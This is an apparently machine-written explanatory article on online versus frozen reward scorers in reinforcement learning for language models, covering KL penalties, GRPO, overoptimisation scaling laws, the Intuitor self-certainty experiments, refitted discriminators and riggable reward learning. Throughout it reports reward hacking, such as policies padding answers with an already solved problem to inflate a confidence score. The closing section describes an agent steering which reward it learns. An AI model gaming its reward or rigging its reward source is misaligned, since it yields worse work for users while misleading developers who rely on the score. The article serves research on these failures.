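# Online and offline reward signals in reinforcement learning: exploitation, stability and cost

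## What is the difference between an online reward and an offline scorer?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring the text it produces and adjusting the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The scorer may be a second neural network, a language model acting as judge, a program that checks answers, or a calculation on the model's own probabilities. An offline (or frozen) scorer keeps the same weights and instructions throughout training. An online scorer changes during training because the model has changed, and the scores it gives are called online rewards. Almost every scorer is wrong about some responses, and training can find and exploit these errors if they stay fixed. Changing the scorer along with the model may remove some of them, but the scorer may also drift.

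Developers apply reinforcement learning after training a model to predict text in a large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions using examples. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the predicted chance that people choose one response over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In a newer form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the response, for example by comparing its final answer with the known solution. Some recent methods compute the reward from the model itself, without people or known solutions.

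### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. At each training step, the policy takes a prompt from a dataset and samples one or more responses. The scorer gives each response a number. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make responses with better scores more probable and those with worse scores less probable. The next step samples from the updated policy, so the responses being scored slowly change too.

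Without some restraint, this procedure raises the reward by any route open to it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, lists repeated text, switches of language and strings of special characters among the results. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the penalised reward for a single response as

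r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the score, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the policy has come to produce some response ten times as often as the reference model would, the charge for that response is about 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. According to Lambert, this is still the most popular form of control in 2026.

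Many of the experiments on online rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original work). It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. The KL penalty is a separate term, with a coefficient β of 0.04 in the original experiments.

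Suppose four responses to the same prompt score 7, 5, 5 and 3. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding ten points to every score would leave the advantages unchanged, so an error that raises a whole group equally does no harm under GRPO. The harmful errors are those that favour some responses to a prompt over others. For example, suppose the scorer overrates long answers and gives the third response, which is padded, 9 when it deserves 5. The mean rises to 6 and the standard deviation to 2.24, and the advantages become +0.45, −0.45, +1.34 and −1.34. The padded response now has the largest advantage, and the best response has about a third of its earlier advantage.

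### Reward hacking

In the padded example, the score no longer reflects the quality of the response. The score is the proxy reward, which training maximises. The quality it is meant to measure is the true reward, which training never observes directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the gap between them as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given prompt and response. In their account, reward hacking happens when optimisation makes responses with a high proxy reward more likely while the true reward falls. The term also covers milder cases, where the true reward only fails to rise. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. As Lambert explains, the policy does get better at what the scorer measures, but the scorer was never a fully accurate measure of quality.

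Measuring the effect is expensive because estimating the true reward takes many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy against a frozen proxy while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

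The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

with a and b as fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a smaller b means that training can go further before it starts to do damage. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed with size. More preference data helped too, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance.

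Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is better and applies this rule to answers far longer than any in that data. Random noise in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. They show that, under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly.

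In these experiments, the KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting point. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how much a policy exploits the scorer's errors but does not correct them. A gold model can show the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people want.

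Later work relates the peak to the amount of data used to train the scorer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and selected or reweighted responses instead of running reinforcement learning. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The amount of optimisation worth doing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Collecting more labels before training improves a frozen scorer, but this seems a slow way to allow more optimisation.

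### Two meanings of "online"

Researchers use "online" to describe both how they obtain responses and how they maintain the scorer, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. In *DeepSeekMath*, online sampling means training on responses from the current policy, and offline sampling means training on responses from the initial model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) also use the word for sampling in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. But the online setup that Gao and colleagues recommend involves periodically training a new reward model on fresh human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already proposed this as "iterated online RLHF".

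In the standard training loop, only the sampling is online. The policy produces new responses at every step, and a frozen scorer rates them.

Sampling new responses during training improves results, but it does not stop reward hacking. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline sampling on four datasets, using the same fixed set of human preferences for both. Online sampling performed better at a given KL divergence and reached a higher peak. With both methods, though, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. We would expect online sampling to show this decline if the new responses are still judged using old preference data.

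### How often the scorer changes

Many scorers never change, including the reward model in the basic RLHF recipe and programs that compare final answers with known solutions.

Developers can also pause periodically to retrain the reward model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two early assistant projects, including Meta's Llama 2, that did this about once a week, using new preference judgements from crowdworkers who talked to the newest models. Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds in simulation, with a gold model in place of the crowdworkers. *DeepSeekMath* reports two rounds in which the reward model continues training on data built from the policy's latest samples, mixed with 10% of older data. The reward model is still frozen within each round, so the policy can exploit the reward model's errors until the next update.

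Gao and colleagues estimated how much such rounds should help. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts a final gold score b · d · log k higher than a single round would give. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It also implies that retraining does not change the losses from noise in the proxy, since those are part of the constant a.

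A slow average updates the scorer at every step, but only slightly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, keep a slow-moving teacher whose weights are a running average of the policy's past weights:

new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · current policy

If α is 0.99, for example, the original teacher's share falls to half after 69 steps. The teacher answers each question several times, and its most common answer serves as the label for the policy's responses.

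The fastest schedule fully updates the reward at every training step. This happens automatically when the reward is calculated from the current policy. A separate reward model can also update at every step, as in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), where it learns from groups of responses that the policy has just produced. Some methods are hard to classify as online or offline, such as the one in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which keeps its reward model and adds penalties as training proceeds.

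### Self-computed rewards, refitted scorers and the outside anchor

Two online scorers on the same schedule can differ in where their information comes from. A self-computed reward comes from the policy alone. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides such rewards into those based on certainty, including a confidence score known as self-certainty, and those based on agreement among several responses. The simplest agreement-based reward is majority voting. Suppose the policy attempts a mathematics problem eight times and answers 12 in five attempts and 15 in three. Each response ending in 12 receives a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. If the correct answer is 15, training pushes the policy toward the wrong answer, and the majority for 12 will probably be larger in the next vote.

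A refitted scorer is a separate model that is retrained during the run on the policy's recent outputs. One example is a reward model that learns from new human comparisons. Another is a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the policy's responses from demonstrations.

The important difference between the two kinds is whether they have an outside anchor, meaning information about quality that the policy cannot change. Human labels, demonstrations and answer-checking programs can all serve as one. A refitted scorer usually has an anchor, because each refit uses labels or demonstrations from outside the policy. A self-computed reward has none; the vote above, for example, is counted the same way whether or not 12 is correct. Such a reward can still be useful because agreement often goes together with correctness, but how often depends on the policy, which changes during training. A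 slow-moving teacher also has no anchor, since it consists entirely of the policy's earlier weights and so adds a delay but no independent information.

Refitting a reward model does not necessarily add new human judgements. The updates in *The Flip Side of RLHF* are self-supervised, so the reward model's main link to human judgement is still the preferences it was first trained on. Wang and colleagues warn that a scorer and a policy that adapt to each other without external grounding can settle on the same shortcuts. A frozen reward model cannot drift in this way, but it was trained on labels for an earlier policy's responses, and those labels become a poorer guide as the current policy moves away from the earlier one.

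## What happened when the same confidence score came from a frozen and from a current model?

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) compares frozen and online scoring by changing only the model that computes the score. Its method, Intuitor, trains a language model with GRPO and uses the model's own confidence as the only reward. When a frozen copy of the starting model computed the score, the policy learned to inflate it after about 100 updates, and its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current policy computed the score. The comparison is a short section of a paper that is mainly about whether a model can improve without correct answers.

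### The self-certainty score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities lie from a uniform distribution, in which every entry is equally likely. For a response o to a question q, it is

self-certainty(o | q) = − 1 / (|o| · |V|) · Σ_i Σ_j log [ |V| · p(j | q, o_<i) ]

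where |o| is the number of tokens in the response, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and p(j | q, o_<i) is the probability of entry j at position i, given the question and the tokens so far. At each position, this is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution. The score is the average over all positions.

With a vocabulary of four words, equal probabilities give a self-certainty of zero. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the four values of log(4p) are 1.03, −0.92, −0.92 and −0.92. Their average is −0.43, so the self-certainty is 0.43. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of about 2.08.

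The unlikely words account for most of this increase. If the top word's probability rises from 0.97 to 0.997 and each of the others falls to 0.001, the score rises to about 3.80, although the model would choose the same word almost every time in both cases. The score has no upper limit, and its formula does not use the correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues had reasons to expect the score to be useful anyway. Models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems. Earlier work had also used self-certainty to pick good answers from a set of candidates, and had found it less biased toward long responses than measures based on entropy or perplexity.

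### The frozen and online runs

Both runs used the same formula, the same algorithm and 224 responses per update. The probabilities in the formula came from the frozen base model in the offline run and from the current policy in the online run. Since the policy starts as the base model, the two scorers are identical at the first step, and any later difference must come from the updating or from chance. The paper's default model is Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, and its default training data are the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set.

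Around the 100th update, the policy with the frozen scorer began appending a second, already solved problem to its answers. Response length jumped and validation accuracy collapsed. The system prompt listed for this model tells it to stop as soon as it has given its final answer, so the policy was apparently not following an instruction that came with every question. The online run showed no such change, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the reward changing along with the policy.

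The exploit appeared within the length of a normal run. The frozen-scorer run had used about 22,400 responses when the padding appeared, while Intuitor normally takes 58 updates of 896 responses each on this model, or about 52,000 responses.

Padding an answer can raise the reward because self-certainty is an average. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each scoring 0.43 as in the first example above. If the policy adds 100 tokens that score 2.08 each, the average rises to about 1.25, although the answer itself is no better. With 300 such tokens, it rises to about 1.67. Extra text raises the reward whenever it is more predictable to the scorer than the answer was, and the policy can choose such text, for example an easy problem with a routine solution.

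GRPO can turn even a small gain of this kind into a large advantage. If six of the seven responses in a group have the same score and the seventh scores higher, the seventh has an advantage of √6, or about 2.45, and the others have −0.41. These advantages are the same whether the scores differ by 0.8 or 0.08, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Real scores vary within a group, which weakens the effect, but a padded response does not need a much higher score to get a large advantage.

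It is less clear why the extra problem hurt accuracy so badly. The grader may have scored the last answer in the response, which now belonged to the wrong problem. If so, the policy may have kept more of its mathematical ability than the accuracy curve suggests, though its responses would still have been worse for a user.

### Results against ground-truth rewards

A stable online score is of little use unless training on it improves the policy, so Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded responses for matching the known answers. Both methods trained on MATH. The table gives the percentage correct on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH500) and two programming tests. LiveCodeBench involves writing working programs, and CRUXEval-O involves predicting what a given program will output.

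| Model | Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| | Known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| | Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (base model) | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| | Known answers | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| | Self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
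| Qwen2.5-14B | None (base model) | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| | Known answers | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| | Self-certainty | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

On mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with self-certainty than with known answers, by 2.4 points on MATH500, or 12 of the 500 questions. On programming, it did better with self-certainty, even though it had trained only on mathematics. The larger models did about equally well or better with self-certainty on most of the tests. A random reward severely damaged the 3-billion-parameter model, so the gains did not come simply from running GRPO with any reward.

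Most of the improvement in mathematics came very early. After ten updates, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly higher than at the end of training. "Stable" here means only that the policy kept an early gain.

The KL penalty had little effect on the mathematics scores. Online training still reached 59.8% on MATH500 with no penalty, so the penalty was probably not what kept the policy from collapsing in runs of this length. It mattered much more for the transfer to programming. The LiveCodeBench score was 15.3% with β at 0.005 but only 8.1% with no penalty, which is below the base model's score.

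The paper gives two values of β for its main run on this model, 0.005 in the text and 0.0005 in an appendix. The first is probably right, because the β = 0.005 run in the penalty experiment has exactly the same scores as the main run. Zhao and colleagues give no separate value for the frozen and online comparison. If they used the default, the policy exploited the frozen scorer despite the penalty. That would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty did not correct a frozen reward model's errors.

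### Exploits of scores from the current model

A score can be unsafe to optimise even when it is computed from the current model. The clearest evidence comes from other experiments in the same paper. In one, Zhao and colleagues dropped GRPO and used negative self-certainty directly as a loss. Under GRPO, the score only affects which finished responses become more likely, whereas the gradient of a direct loss acts on the next-token probabilities themselves, so the model can become more certain about whatever it writes without writing anything better. The score rose quickly and accuracy rose with it at first, but then the model collapsed.

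Other confidence measures failed even under GRPO. Rewarding low entropy, another sign of concentrated probabilities, led a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce the same character for every prompt. Rewarding the total log-probability of the response made the policy's answers shrink rapidly, because every additional token lowers the total. Dividing the total by length reversed the bias, and the policy learned to write overly long answers. All of these rewards came from the current policy, so the choice of formula mattered as well as whether the scoring model was updated.

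Something close to the padding exploit also appeared with online self-certainty. When Zhao and colleagues first applied their original settings to larger models, training broke down almost at once. The 7-billion-parameter model already tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and online training strengthened this tendency. Training became stable after they simplified the system prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses per problem. The table's results for the larger models come from these changed settings. On the 7-billion-parameter model, results rose briefly and then fell at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but not at 1 × 10⁻⁶.

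Zhao and colleagues describe a similar failure on poor data. When questions were incomplete, the policy could become more confident in writing its own problem-like text than in answering. They say the damage was usually small and that models recovered on cleaner data. Still, these cases are hard to reconcile with the heading of their section on the comparison, where they write that online self-certainty "prevents" reward exploitation.

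### How much one comparison can establish

The comparison gives stronger evidence that a policy can exploit a frozen confidence score than that an online score resists exploitation. The appended problems are a clear case of exploitation, and one clear case is enough to show that it can happen. Showing that an online score resists it would take many longer runs under varied conditions. Zhao and colleagues mention no repeats with other random seeds, and they tested only one frozen scorer, the untrained base model. A stronger frozen model might have been harder to exploit. They also compared only the two extremes, so the experiment doesn't show whether updating the scorer every 20 or 50 steps would have been enough.

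The Intuitor researchers also found that, on MATH500, self-certainty separated correct from incorrect responses better in the policy trained with Intuitor than in the one trained on known answers, which they take as further evidence that the online score stayed sound. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for programming in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, a study that included two of the Intuitor researchers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems with no KL penalty. After 105 steps, self-certainty training had raised confidence in right and wrong programs alike, and the score separated them less well than in the model trained with test cases. The subject, the model and the penalty all differed between the two studies, so we cannot tell which of them reversed the result.

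No one appears to have repeated the comparison between frozen and online self-certainty. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reran the online method, Intuitor, on three small models and tested them on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. At each run's best checkpoint, Intuitor had raised average accuracy from 24.0% to 34.5% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 36.1% for GRPO with known answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, Intuitor raised accuracy from 39.2% to 43.5%, compared with 43.8% for GRPO. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it raised accuracy only from 24.7% to 24.9%, while GRPO reached 27.6%. The early gains are therefore real but depend on the model, and accuracy declined on all three models with further training.

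Two other studies compared frozen and moving scorers using different rewards, with conflicting results. In *NOVER* (2025), a proxy model reads the policy's reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. Every 100 steps, the proxy moves 10% of the way toward the current policy. *NOVER* reports that a frozen proxy can diverge from the policy, and that updating it reduced both runaway and collapsed reasoning. This agrees with the Intuitor result, but *NOVER*'s reward is tied to external reference answers, while self-certainty is not.

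In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with majority voting. Training stayed stable when the fixed base model had produced the labels in advance, but eventually collapsed when the labels came from the current policy's own votes. The policy then gave nearly the same final answer to every question.

The type of reward probably explains the disagreement. With a frozen label, only one final answer per question earns the reward, and padding the response doesn't change which one. But any sufficiently predictable text can raise a frozen confidence score. Recomputing the majority vote also removes that single-answer restriction, because the policy can then earn the full reward by giving any answer consistently.

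## Why would an updated scorer be harder to exploit?

An updated scorer is harder to exploit if the reward for an exploit falls as the policy uses that exploit more. This happens when developers keep refitting a discriminator, and it can happen when they retrain a reward model on new human labels. In both cases the correction comes from outside the policy, from the demonstrations or the labels. A self-computed reward has no such source, so neither argument explains why online self-certainty stayed stable in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

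### The best policy under a frozen reward

If the reward r never changes, a single formula gives the policy that maximises it under a KL penalty of strength β. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, state it for the true reward, but it holds for any fixed reward:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp[ r(x, y) / β ]

Perfect training would multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one, which is what the sign ∝ means.

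An error in r goes through the same exponential. If a scorer overrates one kind of response by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the error multiplies the odds of such responses by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model wrote them 1% of the time, the optimal policy would write them about 60% of the time, even though they are no better than the others. The error stays the same as these responses become common, because r does not depend on the policy.

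Raising β to 0.5 cuts the factor from 148 to 2.7. But a response that really is better by 0.5 gets the same smaller factor, so the penalty weakens the correct part of the reward along with the error. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can still lead to different policies. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the formula is only a rough guide to the policy GRPO would produce.

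### A discriminator that keeps up with the policy

A discriminator outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that a response is a demonstration. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy responses. If responses of some type make up a share q_demo of the demonstrations and q_policy of the policy's responses, training chooses the D that maximises

q_demo · log D + q_policy · log(1 − D)

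Setting the slope to zero gives the ideal output:

D = q_demo / (q_demo + q_policy)

This is a standard result. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses log D as the reward for a language model. Unlike r in the previous formula, this reward includes the policy's behaviour in its denominator.

A feature such as a worked example might appear in 20% of the demonstrations but only 5% of the policy's responses. An ideal discriminator would score a response with the feature 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80 and one without it 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 0.46. The table shows how these scores change when developers refit the discriminator to a policy that uses the feature at other rates.

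| Policy responses with the feature | D with it | D without it | Difference in log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.44 | +0.81 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.46 | +0.56 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.67 | −0.98 |
| 93% | 0.18 | 0.92 | −1.66 |

If the discriminator is frozen after its first fit, the policy keeps receiving the second row's reward however often it uses the feature. At β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy raises the ratio of the two scores, 1.75, to the tenth power, which multiplies the odds of using the feature by about 270 and raises its share from 5% to about 93%. The demonstrations did have the feature more often than the initial policy's responses, but the frozen discriminator keeps rewarding it after the policy has overtaken the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues say they refit the discriminator because one fitted only to the initial policy can reward cues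 that no longer separate the current responses from the demonstrations.

Refitting the scorer changes the policy's incentive. The feature adds no reward at a 20% share and reduces reward at 60%. With frequent refits and small policy updates, the share would settle at about 16% in this example, below 20% because the KL penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model's 5%.

A frozen discriminator does not have to overshoot. With β = 0.4, the same frozen scores would take the feature to about 18%, closer to the demonstrations than the refitted version gets with β = 0.1. In theory, rewarding log[D / (1 − D)] with β at exactly 1 would bring every feature to its share in the demonstrations without any refitting, if the first discriminator were accurate for responses that the initial policy almost never wrote. Refitting, by contrast, can correct an overshoot even if nobody knows the right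 β or the right scores in advance.

Refitting the discriminator makes the policy resemble the demonstrations only in ways that the discriminator can measure. If the feature it measures is a bad habit of the people who wrote the demonstrations, the policy learns to copy it. If worked examples help with a fifth of the prompts, a discriminator that records only whether an example is present will accept a policy that adds them to a random fifth. Wiliński and colleagues' discriminator has the same limit. It uses eight measured features, their squares and their products, and they show that it has nothing left to reward once the averages of these quantities match, even if the responses differ in other ways.

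### Refits that are too far apart

The argument so far assumes that the policy moves only a little between refits. Suppose instead that training finds the best policy for each discriminator before developers refit it. In the example with β = 0.1, the first round raises the feature's share from 5% to 93%. The next discriminator penalises the feature so heavily that its share falls almost to zero. The third discriminator gives the feature a perfect score, and its share jumps to 99%. The policy then keeps swinging between the two extremes, and each discriminator is inaccurate by the time the policy has been trained against it.

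In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study this kind of loop, in which the reward depends on the policy in use. They call a policy performatively stable if it is the best response to the reward it produces. They prove that repeated retraining converges to such a policy if the penalty in the training objective is strong enough relative to the reward's sensitivity to the policy, and they prove a similar result for small gradient steps. *Performative Prediction* (2020) had earlier found a threshold of the same kind for ordinary prediction and shown that it was tight, meaning that retraining can fail to converge beyond it.

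The proofs by Mandal and colleagues assume a small, finite set of situations and a different penalty from KL, so their thresholds do not apply to language models. The trade-off still appears in the discriminator example. With full retraining between refits, the swings fade once β reaches roughly 0.4, but the policy then settles at only about 11%. Smaller policy steps with a weaker penalty get closer to the demonstrations but require more refits.

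A stable policy is not necessarily a good one. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, *a* and *b*. If the policy chooses *a* with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*, where ε is a small positive number. Always choosing *b* is stable and earns ½ per step. Choosing *a* with probability ¼ earns ½ + ε/8 on average, because using *a* raises the reward for *b*. Ordinary retraining misses this better policy because it treats the current reward as fixed at each step. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier algorithms for such settings as sharing this limitation.

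Stability is mostly desirable when the scorer is a discriminator, because the stable point lies near the demonstrations. With other online rewards, the scorer and the policy may be perfectly consistent with each other at a point that has little to do with quality.

### New labels where the policy has moved

The argument for retraining a reward model is different, since human preferences do not change just because a response has become common. Retraining helps because the new labels cover the kinds of responses the policy now writes.

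*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels on the initial policy's responses cannot always replace labels on the current policy's responses. It compares an old reward model, which best fits human preferences on the initial policy's responses given unlimited labels, with an updated one, which best fits them on the current policy's responses. On the current responses, the old model's prediction error is at least as large as the updated model's, and the two are generally equal only at the first training step. The best policy for the old model can therefore be worse than the best policy for the updated one, however many labels the old model was trained on.

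The result depends on the reward model being unable to represent human preferences exactly. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 500 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If all the labelled answers have 100 to 300 words, the best line slopes upward, and a million more labels in that range would not change its direction. Labels on answers of 800 to 1,000 words would make the line slope downward, which is the right direction for a policy that now writes at that length. A reward model flexible enough to fit the whole curve could use one fit for every length, but it would still need some labels on long answers to learn where the curve turns.

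Part of the problem comes from compressing preferences into a single score per response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated its data, even with infinite data. A preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people will choose, does not have this dependence in the ideal case. With limited data, it still predicts best where it has the most labels, so switching to one reduces but does not remove the need for new labels.

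Kim and colleagues estimate how much the new labels could reduce the total number needed. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their analysis depends on coverage, which is how well the sampled responses span the differences that matter for the target policy. If the comparisons all come from the initial policy, reaching an error of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. If each batch comes from the latest policy, the number grows only with log(1/ε), because each round brings the policy closer to the target and makes the next round's comparisons more informative. For ε = 0.1, the two factors are 100 and 2.3, ignoring other constants.

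These figures assume that the batches are large enough and that the labels follow the true preferences. If the labeller is biased, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead. Kim and colleagues also design a method that chooses responses before training and needs only two rounds. This supports the view that repeated updating helps because it is one way to get labels on the right responses.

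New labels cannot correct an error that the labellers keep making. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in raters' judgements, caused by their state when rating, can pass into the reward model and then change the odds of different responses during training. If raters prefer confident answers whenever they are tired, a second round of labels from tired raters will contain the same error. Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that preference data often cannot separate features that occur together, such as length and heavy formatting. A correction for length alone may then shift the reward to formatting, yet still pass an audit that checks only length.

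The timing of new labels also matters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the reward model's errors can accumulate and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied responses. If every response to a prompt has the same flaw, comparing them cannot show that people dislike it. The discriminator has an advantage here because the demonstrations still supply responses without the flaw.

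### Why self-computed rewards need another explanation

Self-certainty isn't checked against anything outside the model, so neither kind of correction applies to it. The padding exploit should also still work, because the current policy would find much of the same easy text predictable. If training made the policy write more of this text, the text would probably become even more predictable, so the reward for padding could grow as the policy pads more.

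Updating a scorer can even remove a limit that a frozen one provides. Suppose a policy gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the reward is the log-probability of the answer, and β is 0.5. If a frozen copy of the initial policy computes the reward, the best policy gives the first answer 77% of the time, and further training does not change that. If developers recompute the reward from each new policy and train again, the share rises to 94% and then 99.8%, whether or not the first answer is correct. This is a simple case of sharpening, and self-certainty uses a different formula, but it shows that recomputing a reward does not in itself prevent exploitation.

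Zhao and colleagues say the theory behind their method needs further work. They suggest larger runs will probably need either periodic updates to the confidence score, to keep it calibrated, or a mixture of frozen and online scoring. Several mechanisms could explain why their online run was stable, but those described below are conjectures, and the published runs cannot distinguish between them.

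An updated scorer may be harder to exploit because padding raises the score less as the policy grows more confident in its real answers. In the earlier padding example, doubling the length of the answer raised its average score by about 0.83. If online training raised the score of the unpadded answer from 0.43 to 1.5, the same padding would add only 0.29. A frozen scorer always gives the same text the same score, so the gain from padding would shrink only if the policy changed what it wrote. GRPO weakens this explanation because it can turn even a small gain into a large advantage, but other differences within a group would more often hide a smaller gain.

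Another possible explanation is that a model's confidence is most informative about its own writing. The frozen base model had to score text it would rarely have produced, and its confidence in that text may have stopped tracking correctness. The current policy always scores its own samples. This explanation resembles the argument for new labels, except that nobody checks whether the scores are still right. The programming study by Jin and colleagues counts against this explanation, because the current model's confidence became a poorer guide to correctness than the confidence of a model trained with test cases.

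The online run may also not have found the exploit. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy happens to sample, and with only one online and one offline run to compare, the difference could be due to chance. This explanation best fits the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose tendency to add unrelated problems grew stronger under online self-certainty.

Researchers could test this with fairly little compute by using the online policy to score the padded responses from the frozen run at the same update. If the online policy also scored them above unpadded answers, its reward had the same weakness, and the policy in the stable run simply had not exploited it. If it scored them below unpadded answers, updating had changed the incentive to pad.

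### A learner that steers its own reward

The main theoretical objection to online rewards is that they let the learner influence what it will be rewarded for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. The agent chooses actions over several steps, knows how the learning process works, and tries to score well on whichever reward function it ends up with.

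The main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer. The banker reward function gives 10 for success, and the doctor function gives 1. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask, and a child who wants a high reward will ask the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have:

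- A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable, as in the example.
- A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function (or the probabilities of different ones), and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. Asking is harmless in this sense if both parents are certain to agree.

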